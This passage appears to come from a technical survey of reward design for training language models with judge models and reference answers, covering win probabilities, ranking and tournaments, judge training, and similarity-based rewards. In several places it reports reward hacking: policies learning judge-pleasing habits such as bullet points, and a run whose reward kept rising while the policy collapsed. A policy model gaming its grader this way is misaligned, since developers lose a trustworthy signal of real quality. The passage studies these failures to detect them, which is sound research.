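The company collected candidate references from its own and other developers' models and checked their quality. It then used a trained judge to compare the candidates in a tournament and select the most suitable reference for each request.

In the kitchen example, A is about as good as the reference and the other three are worse, so the rewards are 0, −1, −1 and −1. A's advantage is 1.73, and the others each get −0.58. A now gets a higher reward than the padded C, but B, which warns about the knife, gets the same reward as D, which calls the kitchen safe.

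The strength of the reference also matters. If every response in a group beats it, or every response loses to it, the rewards are equal and the advantages are 0. A fixed reference can therefore stop providing a training signal once the policy has overtaken it.

The developers of Step 3.5 Flash used a win probability, which keeps more detail. Their judge produces a confidence score for each comparison, and the system converts this score into a win rate using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of contests between two competitors. In its usual form, a score s becomes

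P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

so a score of 0 gives 0.5 and a score of 1.4 gives 0.80. Two responses that both lose to the reference can still have different rewards if one loses more narrowly.

Huang and colleagues tested scores and comparisons as rewards, using the same judge. One reward was a score from 1 to 10, and another was 1 or 0 depending on whether the response beat a reference from GPT-4o. The comparison raised the average result from 35.8 to 39.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 63.0 to 67.0 for Qwen3-8B. A third reward, a score from 1 to 10 guided by criteria written for each request, did as well as the comparison, with 40.1 and 67.1. Plain scoring may therefore be weaker largely because its criteria are vague. GPT-4o graded all the tests, which could have favoured the policies that learned to beat its answers.

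### Ranking the responses in a group

A judge can also compare the sampled responses with one another. This is useful for judges that rank better than they score, as some judges of images do. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, the response in place k, counting the best as 0, gets the reward

r = 1 − k / (N − 1)

where N is the number of responses. The kitchen responses rank A, C, B, D, so their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Ranking separates all four, but it ignores how far apart they are. B's useful warning now becomes less likely, and the penalty for D is smaller than it was with the original scores.

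Ranking also produces a training signal when the responses don't differ in quality. Four equally good responses would still get advantages from −1.34 to 1.34 if the judge had to order them. Ranking solves the problem of bunched scores only if the judge's comparisons are more reliable than its scores. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) describes a more selective use, in which responses compete in a tournament only if their verifiable rewards are all the same.

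On travel-planning tasks, the policy that Zhang and colleagues trained with ranks had an average win rate of 41.8% against a baseline, while one trained on single scores with GRPO had 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning. Part of the difference may come from extra information, because the judge that ranked responses also read their reasoning and tool use, while the judge that scored them read only the final answers.

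Wang and colleagues make a more controlled case for ranking. They trained a scalar reward model and a generative one on the same human preferences. The generative model was much better at picking the preferred response, but most of this advantage disappeared when its probabilities served as rewards. They therefore counted wins instead:

r = α × number of wins

where α is a scaling factor, usually 0.1. The opponents are either the other responses in the group or a fixed set of anchors, which are responses that a reference policy wrote before training. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 8-billion-parameter reward models, eight responses per question and eight anchors. GPT-5 judged the AlpacaEval 2 test.

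| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 8.2 hours |
| Probability of beating the policy's most likely response | 35.8 | 10.5 hours |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 13.2 hours |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 10.6 hours |
| Wins within the group, eight votes per comparison | 40.0 | 15.2 hours |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 11.8 hours |

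Counting wins takes more judge calls than using a single probability, so the researchers also tested the probability method with the same number of calls. With 3-billion-parameter judges, averaging the repeated probabilities scored 30.1 and taking a majority vote scored 32.8, compared with 36.4 for counting wins within the group and 35.8 for counting wins against anchors. The extra judge calls alone don't explain the improvement.

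Comparisons within a group can contradict one another. The judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no consistent order. Wang and colleagues resolve such cycles by looking for the order that contradicts the fewest judgments. Removing this step lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger one.

They also argue that win counts reflect how much better one response is than another. This is more convincing for wins against anchors than for wins within a group. If eight responses are strictly ranked against each other, their win counts always run from 7 down to 0, however much they differ in quality. Against anchors, two similar responses can win equally often, and a much better one can win many more times.

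*Tournament Style RL* (ICML 2026) also uses fixed opponents. Before training, the developers collect a small set of reference answers of varying quality and rank them. The judge compares each new response with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons the response wins. Because the references range from weak to strong, even a poor policy should win some comparisons, and a good one should still lose some. The method beat existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two models, and human raters also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons.

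Fixed opponents also let developers track progress. If the policy wins 40% of its contests in the first week and 60% in the second, it has improved by the judge's standard. When responses in a group compete against each other instead, the total number of wins is fixed, so the average stays flat even if every response gets better. According to *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), the reward curve from such tournaments does not reliably show convergence, and developers have to measure progress with separate tests.

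### Adding format and length terms

The judge's reward is often only part of the total. A common addition is a format reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags, which a program can check. Wang and colleagues simply add the two:

r = r_rank + r_format

Here r_format is 1 for the right format and 0 otherwise. With eight responses and α at 0.1, wins within the group add at most 0.7 to the reward. A response that wins every comparison in the wrong format therefore gets a lower reward than one that loses every comparison in the right format, so the model learns the format first. Once every response follows the format, the format reward is the same across the group and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean.

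The scaling factor α affects this balance. Results were stable for values between 0.05 and 0.5 and gradually declined above 1.0. Large values may have made the format reward too small to matter. This seems more likely than the researchers' suggestion that large values amplify noise, because they prove that multiplying all the rewards changes nothing when ranking is the only term.

Some developers don't reward format. Su and colleagues left it out because their judge can read answers in any layout, and because rigid format rules may limit what a policy tries. Failing a requirement can also override the judge's verdict. During the training of Step 3.5 Flash, a response got a reward of 0 if it contained invented citations, overconfident claims or a mixture of languages, however well it did against the reference. For instructions with explicit constraints, MiniMax combined a rule that checked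 the constraints with a judge that assessed quality.

To discourage needlessly long answers, Step 3.5 Flash subtracts a length penalty from the judge's confidence score before converting it into a win probability. The penalty lowers the reward most when the contest is close. For example, a penalty of 0.5 would reduce a score of 1.4 to 0.9 and the reward from 0.80 to 0.71. For a clear winner with a score of 4, the same penalty would reduce the reward only from 0.98 to 0.97.

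A penalty applied after the judge's reward can have a larger effect than its size suggests. If all four responses in a group pass and one loses 0.01 for being too long, dividing by the standard deviation gives the long response an advantage of −1.73, the same as D got for calling the kitchen safe. When the judge's rewards are equal, the length penalty determines the whole update, and the policy may learn to be brief by leaving out useful detail. Skipping the division keeps the effect proportional to the penalty.

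### The cost of grading

The number of judge calls depends on what the judge compares. For m responses to one question:

- Scoring each response, or comparing it with one reference, takes m calls.
- Comparing each response with n anchors takes m × n calls.
- Comparing every pair of responses takes m(m − 1) / 2 calls.

With eight responses, making one call per response takes 8 calls, comparing each response with eight anchors takes 64, and comparing every pair takes 28. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, and taking eight votes multiplies it by eight. Each call also takes longer when the judge has to read two long responses.

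Wang and colleagues present anchors as a way to use fewer judge calls than comparing every pair of responses, but with eight anchors this is true only for groups of 18 or more. In their runs with groups of eight, anchors needed more than twice as many calls, yet training took less time, possibly because a comparison with an anchor can start as soon as a response is complete, while a comparison within the group has to wait for both responses.

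Tournaments can reduce the number of comparisons further. Zhang and colleagues tested five formats on travel planning with groups of eight, judging each pair in both orders.

| Format | Comparisons | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each response against one anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system, pairing responses with equal records | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
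| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

In the seeded format, each response is first compared with the policy's most likely response, which gives a rough ranking. A knockout tournament then pairs the highest-ranked response with the lowest-ranked, so that two strong responses are less likely to meet early. The format needed half as many comparisons as judging every pair and did almost as well. For groups of 16, it would need 30 comparisons instead of 120.

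## Training a judge and testing it before use

A developer can turn a general-purpose language model into a judge just by writing a prompt. Training a judge takes labelled examples and more computing power, and sometimes makes the judge worse.

### When a prompt is enough

A prompted model often works well for comparing a short answer with a reference. Aggarwal and colleagues tested several judges on the 168 disputed cases of mathematical equivalence that they had used to check o3. Qwen3-4B, a small general model with no special training, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 95.2% of the time. Four judges that other groups had trained specifically to check answers agreed with them between 81.6% and 91.7% of the time.

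Training a judge is more useful when the best available model is too large to run on every response, which is why Su and colleagues trained a small verifier. It can also help when general models handle the material poorly, as they may with images, or when the judge has to determine whether a response is right without a reference.

### The training loop

Most recent judges learn through reinforcement learning, the same method that later trains the policy:

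1. The developer collects several responses to each question, ideally from the policy that the judge will grade.
2. People, or a stronger model, label each response as correct or incorrect, or mark the better of two.
3. The judge reads the question and the response, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. It does this several times for each example.
4. A verdict that matches the label earns a reward of 1, and any other verdict earns 0. The update then makes the reasoning that led to matching verdicts more likely.

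The labels should be balanced. If 80% of the responses were incorrect, a judge could earn 80% of the available reward by rejecting everything. Once the judge is good enough, the developer usually stops training it and uses its verdicts to train the policy.

### Judges trained on the policy's own responses

Aggarwal and colleagues used this loop to train Qwen3-32B as a judge for a much smaller policy, Qwen3-1.7B. The policy wrote 16 responses to each mathematics problem in a set, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled each response correct or incorrect. This gave 18,774 examples after balancing. The researchers trained one version of the judge with the reference answer in its prompt and another without it.

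Each judge then graded the policy as it trained on 3,000 problems whose answers a rule-based verifier can't reliably check. The table shows the policy's average score on five mathematics contests and its score on a set of physics problems. Before training, the policy scored 35.2 on the contests and 15.6 on the physics problems.

| Source of reward | Mathematics, no reference | Mathematics, with reference | Physics, no reference | Physics, with reference |
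|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based verifier | – | 35.7 | – | 16.0 |
| Scalar reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 36.0 | – | 16.9 | – |
| Prompted Qwen3-1.7B | 38.8 | 40.7 | 17.8 | 16.9 |
| Prompted GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3 | – | 16.4 | – |
| Prompted Qwen3-32B | 41.9 | 41.2 | 16.5 | 18.3 |
| Trained Qwen3-32B | 43.4 | 43.2 | 18.8 | 19.4 |

Without a reference, prompting Qwen3-32B as the judge produced about four-fifths of the improvement in mathematics that the trained version did. Training the judge added 1.5 points without a reference and 2.1 with one. These differences are small for contests such as AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, and the results have no margins of error.

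The reference made the judge much more accurate but barely improved the policy. On held-out responses, it raised the accuracy of the prompted Qwen3-32B by 16 points. The trained judge reached 92% with a reference, about 10 points more than without one, yet the policies trained with and without the reference did equally well in mathematics. One possible reason is that scattered errors don't push the policy in any consistent direction, so they mainly slow training. In mathematics, only the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, produced a better policy with a reference, which fits the earlier finding that weak judges gain most from one.

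A judge that works without references lets developers train on problems that have no known answer. The policy scored 43.4 after training on hard-to-check problems with the trained judge and no references, compared with 39.6 after training on problems chosen to be easy to check, with a rule-based verifier and references. The judge still depended on outside knowledge, because its training labels came from a larger model.

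The source of the training responses mattered more than the reference. The policy scored 41.1 in mathematics when the researchers trained the judge on responses from Llama-3.1-8B instead of the policy's own, and 40.4 when they used responses from Qwen3-8B. Both scores are below the 41.9 it reached with an untrained judge. Each judge had improved on held-out responses from the model that supplied its training data, so anyone who tested it on those responses would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

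Training the judge also helped only when the judge was more capable than the policy. When Qwen3-1.7B learned to judge its own responses, its accuracy as a judge hardly changed, and the resulting policy scored 37.8, a point below the policy that used the prompted judge.

For open-ended requests, Aggarwal and colleagues prompted Qwen3-1.7B to compare pairs of its own responses instead of training a judge. This raised its AlpacaEval score from 37.5 to 43.9, while the scalar reward model raised it to 43.0.

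### Right verdicts for bad reasons

A judge that chooses between two responses can be right by luck. If it can tell which is better in half of the pairs and guesses in the rest, its accuracy will be about 75%, and about a third of its correct verdicts will be guesses. Training rewards those correct guesses too, along with whatever reasoning came before them.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. This was very rare on mathematics problems, because a wrong method seldom leads to the right number. When models judged pairs of responses with human preference labels, the explanation was flawed in 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. Some of these explanations were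 false, and others raised trivial points and missed the main fault.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this problem spurious correctness. In their example, someone writes that their presentation went terribly, and a judge compares a sympathetic response that uses bullet points with a cold, clinical one. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic response, but because its bullet points make it easier to read. The policy never sees this explanation, but the judge's reason still matters. A judge that prefers bullet points will also choose a cold response that has them over a sympathetic one that doesn't, and the policy will learn to use them.

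To measure the problem, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair of responses, based on the human label or the reviewers' comments. Gemini then identified the decisive points in the reference and checked whether the judge's explanation included them. The table compares two judges on three benchmarks of human preferences. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts whose explanation failed this check.

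| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Bad reasons, Qwen3-14B | Bad reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The researchers then used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy also improved on separate tests, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed. The judges differ in size and training as well as in their explanations, so we can't conclude from this comparison alone that bad explanations caused the collapse.

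The measurement probably favours models that reason like Gemini 3 Pro, which itself had the lowest rates of bad reasons, 1.6% to 5.6%. A judge with a different but valid reason could also fail the check. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think it is rare because other strong models also had low rates, such as GPT-5 with reasoning at 3.4% to 11.7%.

### Rewarding sound explanations

The obvious remedy is to grade the judge's explanation as well as its verdict. Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 only if the verdict is correct and the explanation covers the decisive points in the reference explanation. GPT-OSS-120B checks this during training because Gemini would cost too much.

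Training on verdicts alone raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with bad reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training with the stricter reward raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered that share to 29.2%.

Training the judge on explanations as well as verdicts also improved the policy. The policy, Qwen3-8B, averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks before training. It reached 59.1 with the untrained 14-billion-parameter judge, 59.4 with the judge trained on verdicts alone and 61.7 with the judge trained on both. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the scores were 58.1, 57.6 and 59.7, in the same order. The gains were mostly in general conversation. On IFBench, which tests following precise instructions, the policy's score fell from 32.0 before training to 26.9 with the 8-billion-parameter judge trained on both.

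Wang and colleagues used comments from human reviewers as the reference. They first tested whether models could recognise a flawed explanation, using 49 examples they had labelled themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it assessed the explanation directly and 92% when it compared the explanation's main points with a reviewer's. GPT-5 mini improved from 49% to 86%. The sample is small, but these large improvements suggest that a reference helps models grade explanations much as it helps them grade answers.

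In their method, the judge's reward is

- −1 if the output has an invalid format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the explanation doesn't match the reviewer's
- 1 + λ if both are right, where λ is between 0 and 1

Few datasets include reviewers' comments, so a second model learns to predict the score of the judge's explanation for pairs that have only a label. This model has to keep learning while the judge trains, because a frozen version became less accurate as the judge's explanations changed. Leaving out the second model and rewarding explanations only where comments existed worked worse than ignoring explanations.

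Across seven benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6% without the explanation reward and 63.4% with it. (The paper gives 64.8% for the second figure, but the seven scores average 63.4%.) The difference was clearer in policy training. After 100 steps, the policy trained with the explanation-rewarded judge won 52.3% of comparisons with the policy trained by a verdict-only judge, and lost 39.4%. Its responses were shorter, so it didn't win by writing more. The explanation reward made each step of training the judge take 26% longer.

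Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, point out that a single score doesn't tell the judge what its explanation got wrong. In their method, one model writes a list of points that a good explanation of the pair should cover, having first learned from reviewers' comments. Another model marks each point as correct, missing or misstated. The score for the explanation is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of correct, missing and misstated points. With three correct points, one missing and one misstated, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. A misstated point lowers the score more than a missing one. As in Wang and colleagues' method, only explanations with a correct verdict earn this extra reward.

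The list also helps when all of the judge's sampled verdicts on a pair are wrong, which would normally teach the judge nothing. The system shows the judge the list and the marks for one of its explanations, without revealing the correct verdict, and asks it to try again. If the new verdict is correct, it replaces the old one in the group.

Li and colleagues trained two models on 12,000 pairs with reviewers' comments and 48,000 with only a label. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

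| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In this comparison, Wang and colleagues' method did no better than training on verdicts alone. It may have been at a disadvantage, because Li and colleagues used a smaller dataset and were testing a rival method, but the result still casts doubt on how widely Wang and colleagues' method helps.

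The Gemma judges then provided the rewards for training a policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for 100 steps. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the policy's score fell from 84.8 to 83.7 with the verdict-only judge and rose to 87.1 with Li and colleagues' judge. On AlpacaEval, it rose from 39.6 to 40.5 and 42.8, respectively. The gains with Li and colleagues' judge are modest, but larger on both tests than those from Wang and colleagues' method.

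None of the three studies gave its judges a reference answer, so they didn't test whether one would reduce the problem. It might, because a reference gives the judge the essential points before it starts reasoning. The problem can also arise when a judge marks a single response correct or incorrect, since there are again only two possible verdicts.

### Training multimodal judges with few labels

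Preference labels for responses about images and video are much scarcer than labels for text. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, therefore teach a judge to compare responses in text first and then transfer the skill to images. The training has three stages:

1. The judge learns from 400,000 labelled pairs of text responses, after learning to imitate 40,000 written explanations. The part of the model that processes images doesn't change.
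2. The judge trains on 20,000 multimodal examples in which a caption by GPT-5 replaces each image or video. It then learns to produce the same captions and reasoning when it sees the images themselves.
3. The judge trains on 20,000 examples with the original images and videos.

In tests using InternVL3.5-8B, this judge was more accurate than one trained only on the multimodal labels. It scored 75.9% versus 66.6% on VL-RewardBench, which tests judgments of answers about images, and 80.5% versus 76.2% on Multimodal RewardBench. On GenAI-Bench, where the judge compares generated images, it scored 75.7% versus 70.2%.

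The text stage produced most of the improvement. Removing it lowered accuracy on VL-RewardBench to 68.8%, while removing the final stage of training on images lowered it only to 72.6%. The method therefore reduces the need for multimodal labels, but it requires a very large number of text labels. Text training may also leave some visual weaknesses uncorrected. The new judge slightly outscored Gemini 3 Pro on VL-RewardBench, where Gemini scored 73.4%, but trailed it by more than 10 points on Multimodal RewardBench, where Gemini scored 91.1%.

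Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *MR. Judge*, avoid the need for preference labels by making good answers worse. They start with an image, a question and the existing answer from a fine-tuning dataset. A model then rewrites the answer to include one of four kinds of fault:

- a misreading of the image, such as a wrong colour or an object that isn't there
- missing information
- faulty reasoning, such as a wrong calculation
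- a false fact about the world

For the laptop question, the answer "bright pink" might become "silver". The judge sees two to four candidate answers in random order and has to pick the original. The reference answer serves as the label, and the judge is never told which candidate it is. The reference answer doesn't have to be perfect, only better than the altered versions, and a model can make an answer worse more reliably than it can score one.

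Before reinforcement learning, Pi and colleagues trained the judge to imitate long explanations from a text-only reasoning model. They gave that model a description of the image and a hint about the right choice, then removed all mention of the hint from its explanations. This method quickly produces explanations with correct verdicts, but a model given such a hint may make up reasons to fit it, so the explanations could teach the judge the same fault that Lai and colleagues found. During reinforcement learning, the judge's reasoning became repetitive or never ended, so Pi and colleagues gave no reward to outputs longer than 1,024 tokens.

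The 7-billion-parameter judge chose correctly on 75.5% of VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o. When the benchmark's three categories count equally, as in the figures for *MSRL*, the scores are 71.1% and 62.4%. The judge scored highest, 83.2%, on questions about hallucination, the first kind of fault in its training data. On reasoning, it scored 61.4%, below GPT-4o's 70.5%.

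Pi and colleagues also had the judge choose the best of four answers on the visual test MM-Vet. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 64.0 to 67.8 and a small InternVL model's from 52.3 to 60.0, so the judge could recognise better answers among responses that no one had deliberately damaged. Training a policy is a harder test because the policy's mistakes change as it learns and may stop resembling the faults a model would insert. Aggarwal and colleagues' results suggest that a developer should add labelled responses from the policy itself.

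### Testing a judge against human labels

To test a judge, a developer needs human-labeled responses that the judge did not see in training. For pairwise grading, the usual measure is how often the judge agrees with human preferences. For correct-or-incorrect verdicts, the developer should measure how often the judge accepts wrong answers separately from how often it rejects correct ones, because the two errors can affect training very differently.

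Aggarwal and colleagues' results show how misleading a single accuracy figure can be. On the 168 disputed cases, Ma and colleagues' small judge agreed with the human labels 82.7% of the time. It recognised 93% of the correct answers, but 17% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on their own problems, which have complex mathematical objects as answers, and measured its average score on tests of mathematics and science:

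| Source of reward | Agreement with human labels | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 13.3 |
| Rule-based verifier | 6.0% | 16.3 |
| Ma and colleagues' judge | 82.7% | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 31.8 |

Training with the small judge left the policy worse than it was before training, and worse than training with the rule-based verifier did. The verifier's 6% is artificially low because the test consists of cases on which it disagreed with o3, but a developer who relied on this test would still have chosen the small judge. Accepting wrong answers can teach a policy to produce more of them, whereas the main effect of rejecting correct answers is that the policy doesn't learn from them.

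The result also depends on the task. When the answers were mostly numbers, all three sources of reward gave similar scores, between 28.7 and 30.5. With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and a different set of hard-to-check problems, the small judge did slightly better than the rules, at 37.7 against 35.7.

Public leaderboards have the same limitation. Skywork-Reward-V2 was the best publicly available model on RewardBench 2 when Aggarwal and colleagues ran their experiments. It raised the policy's mathematics score by only 0.8 points, while an ordinary Qwen3-1.7B with a prompt raised it by 3.6.

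Lai and colleagues compared their judges' benchmark scores with the results of the policies trained using those judges. The policy results had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with accuracy, depending on the benchmark, but 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of pairs on which both the verdict and the explanation were right. However, much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B, the judge whose policy collapsed. Among the other six judges with published results, the correlation on HelpSteer3 is about 0.8 for accuracy and 0.9 for the stricter measure. So accuracy may often be a reasonable guide but still fail to reveal the occasional judge that ruins a policy.

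*CE-RM* (Hu, He et al., 2026) offers another explanation for the gap. In most benchmarks, a judge chooses between two responses, while training usually requires consistent scores for a whole group. If the judge makes up new criteria for each response, it may reward one for brevity and another for thoroughness, even though both answer the same question.

In a test of this, Qwen3-Max scored responses one at a time in three ways. The benchmarks have different numbers of responses per question.

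| Criteria | RewardBench (2 responses) | RewardBench 2 (4 responses) | RM-Bench (6 responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None written out | 90.0% | 76.7% | 79.8% |
| Written anew for each response | 90.3% | 78.8% | 81.5% |
| Written once from the question | 90.6% | 79.8% | 83.0% |

The advantage of shared criteria over separate ones grew from 0.3 points with two responses to 1.5 with six. This fits the explanation, although the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and subject matter. A reference answer may help similarly, since it gives the judge one standard for the whole group.

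Hu and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to write criteria from the question alone and score each response against them. For each question, the judge writes four sets of criteria and uses each set to score a better and a worse response twice. The reward for each set is the share of comparisons in which the better response scores higher. Trained on about 5,700 labelled pairs, the judge averaged 77.4% on five benchmarks, and the researchers report that it improved policies more than other judges did.

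They also attribute the gap to pairwise judging itself, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment on open-ended requests, comparing every pair of responses raised the policy's AlpacaEval score to 43.9, while scoring each response separately raised it to 40.1. The main drawback of comparing pairs may be the number of judge calls it takes.

Testing the judge on groups of responses from the current policy, labelled by people, would be more informative than using a public benchmark. The developer can check how often the judge accepts bad responses and read some of its explanations for correct verdicts. A short training run, with a separate measure of the policy's quality, could then reveal problems like the one with RRM-32B, where the reward kept rising as the policy got worse. The developer should repeat the test with fresh responses as training continues, because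 a judge that was accurate on early responses may be less accurate on later ones.

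## Other ways to use a reference answer as a reward

A judge that compares whole answers has to run on every response, and a bad judge can ruin the policy. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to turn a reference answer into a reward. Some methods count the words a response shares with the reference, or measure how probable the reference becomes after the policy's reasoning. Others break the reference into small checks and grade the response on each one separately.

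### Word overlap and embedding similarity

BLEU, the translation metric from 2002, measures how many of a response's words and phrases also occur in the reference:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of the response's n-word sequences that appear in the reference, for n from 1 to 4, and wₙ is the weight given to pₙ, usually 1/4. BP, which penalises short responses, is 1 if the response is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the response.

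Suppose the reference is "It is not safe for a toddler to play in this kitchen". The response "It is safe for a toddler to play in this kitchen" scores 0.78 out of 1, because leaving out "not" changes only a few phrases. "Keep small children out of here" scores 0, because it shares no words with the reference.

Embedding similarity partly solves the problem of paraphrase. BERTScore, for example, represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context, then matches words whose numbers are similar. "Small children" can match "toddler", but the sentence without "not" still gets a high score because nearly all of its words have a close match.

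*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that, despite these flaws, BLEU agreed with people surprisingly often. The comparison used 889 pairs of chatbot responses with human preferences, and strong models wrote the references. BLEU with five references chose the preferred response 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% and 77.6% for two scalar reward models and 65.1% for always choosing the longer response. (The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model.) BLEU probably does well because few real pairs differ only by a single "not". The better response more often has the right facts and format, so it shares more phrases with the references.

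Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in training. They chose the 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the grader.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references once | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
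| Imitating them for as many steps as reinforcement learning | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Scalar reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

As a reward, BLEU came close to the scalar reward model and was up to 48 times as fast to compute. However, training the models to imitate the same references for the same number of steps worked better than the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and about as well on Llama, so a developer who already has good references may gain little from using BLEU as a reward.

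The method also depends heavily on the length of the references. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references were 4.5 times as long as the chatbot responses in the preference test. In a smaller training run with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 34.6 with Gemini's references, compared with 45.3 with the dataset's own. BERTScore and BLEU both averaged 44.2 with five references. These results are more favourable to similarity measures than those of Shi and colleagues, who gained much less from ROUGE and BERTScore than from a judge with the reference.

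### The probability of the reference

Chen and colleagues' GRPO-CARE gives a bonus for reasoning that makes the response's own answer likely. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, instead reward reasoning that makes the reference answer likely, again without a judge:

1. The policy writes its reasoning and a final answer.
2. The system removes the final answer and puts the reference in its place.
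3. The policy reads this new text and calculates the probability of each token in the reference.
4. The reward is the average of these probabilities, minus the average when the reference follows the question with no reasoning in between.

In symbols,

reward = r − r′, limited to the range from 0 to 1

where r is the average with the reasoning and r′ the average without it. If the reference has an average probability of 0.3 without reasoning and 0.8 with it, the reward is 0.5. Subtracting r′ means the policy earns nothing for answers that were easy to guess from the question.

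One unexpected word, such as a synonym, could dominate a reward that multiplied the probabilities of the reference's tokens instead of averaging them. Suppose a reference's three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and a slightly better line of reasoning raises the first to 0.05. The average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55, but the product becomes five times as large. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a product-based reward, its score on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, fell from 41.4 before training to 33.5. With the average, it rose to 55.4.

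They trained on 77,000 non-mathematics questions from Ma and colleagues' dataset. On seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6 with the probability reward, 52.6 with a rule-based verifier and 40.9 before training. The model that Ma and colleagues had trained with their small judge averaged 52.0, but on a different selection of questions. The probability reward had a larger advantage over the rule-based verifier for Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 42.3 with the probability reward and 38.5 with the rules.

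Yu and colleagues also used human labels to test how well each reward separated correct responses to 50 general questions from incorrect ones. A perfect reward would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5. The rules scored 0.61 and Ma and colleagues' judge scored 0.69. The probability reward beat both, even when a model with half a billion parameters calculated it.

The main weakness comes from the second step, which replaces the policy's final answer with the reference, so the reward never depends on the answer the policy gave. If the reasoning correctly identifies a laptop as bright pink but the response ends with "silver", the response still earns the full reward, and the update makes the wrong answer more likely along with the correct reasoning. A judge that reads only the final answer can instead reward faulty reasoning that ends in a correct answer.

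Like GRPO-CARE, the method suits short answers better than long ones, because a long answer can be worded equally well in many ways. The experiments used only text, so they provide no direct evidence about questions with images.

### Keywords and small programs

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, designed a method for open-ended requests, RLVRR, that uses a language model only before training. The model lists the key points a response should cover, then picks out the words in the reference that express each one. These keywords make up about 15% of the reference. During training, a program finds the keywords in each response and calculates

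r_content = (1/M) Σ LCS(K_ref, K_resp) / max(|K_ref|, |K_resp|)

where M is the number of key points, and K_ref and K_resp are the lists of keywords found in the reference and the response for one key point. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both lists. With several references, the system takes the best match for each key point.

Suppose the keywords for the kitchen are "pan handle", "stove", "knife" and "low table". A response that mentions each once in this order scores 1. A response that goes through the list twice has eight keywords, of which four match in order, so it scores 0.5. This stops the policy from gaining reward by repeating itself, but it also penalises some good answers. A response that describes the knife on the low table before the pan handle on the stove also scores 0.5, although it is as useful as the one that scores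 1.

Style has a separate reward. The language model writes three to six short Python functions that check features of the reference such as its length, number of paragraphs and use of headings, and gives each function a weight. The total reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

Jiang and colleagues compared this method with several others, using 10,000 prompts and references from GPT-4o mini. The rubric judge in the table, also GPT-4o mini, checked each response against a list of criteria. The scores are averages over five benchmarks of open-ended requests, and the last column shows how much longer each training step took than with a random reward.

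| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 | – |
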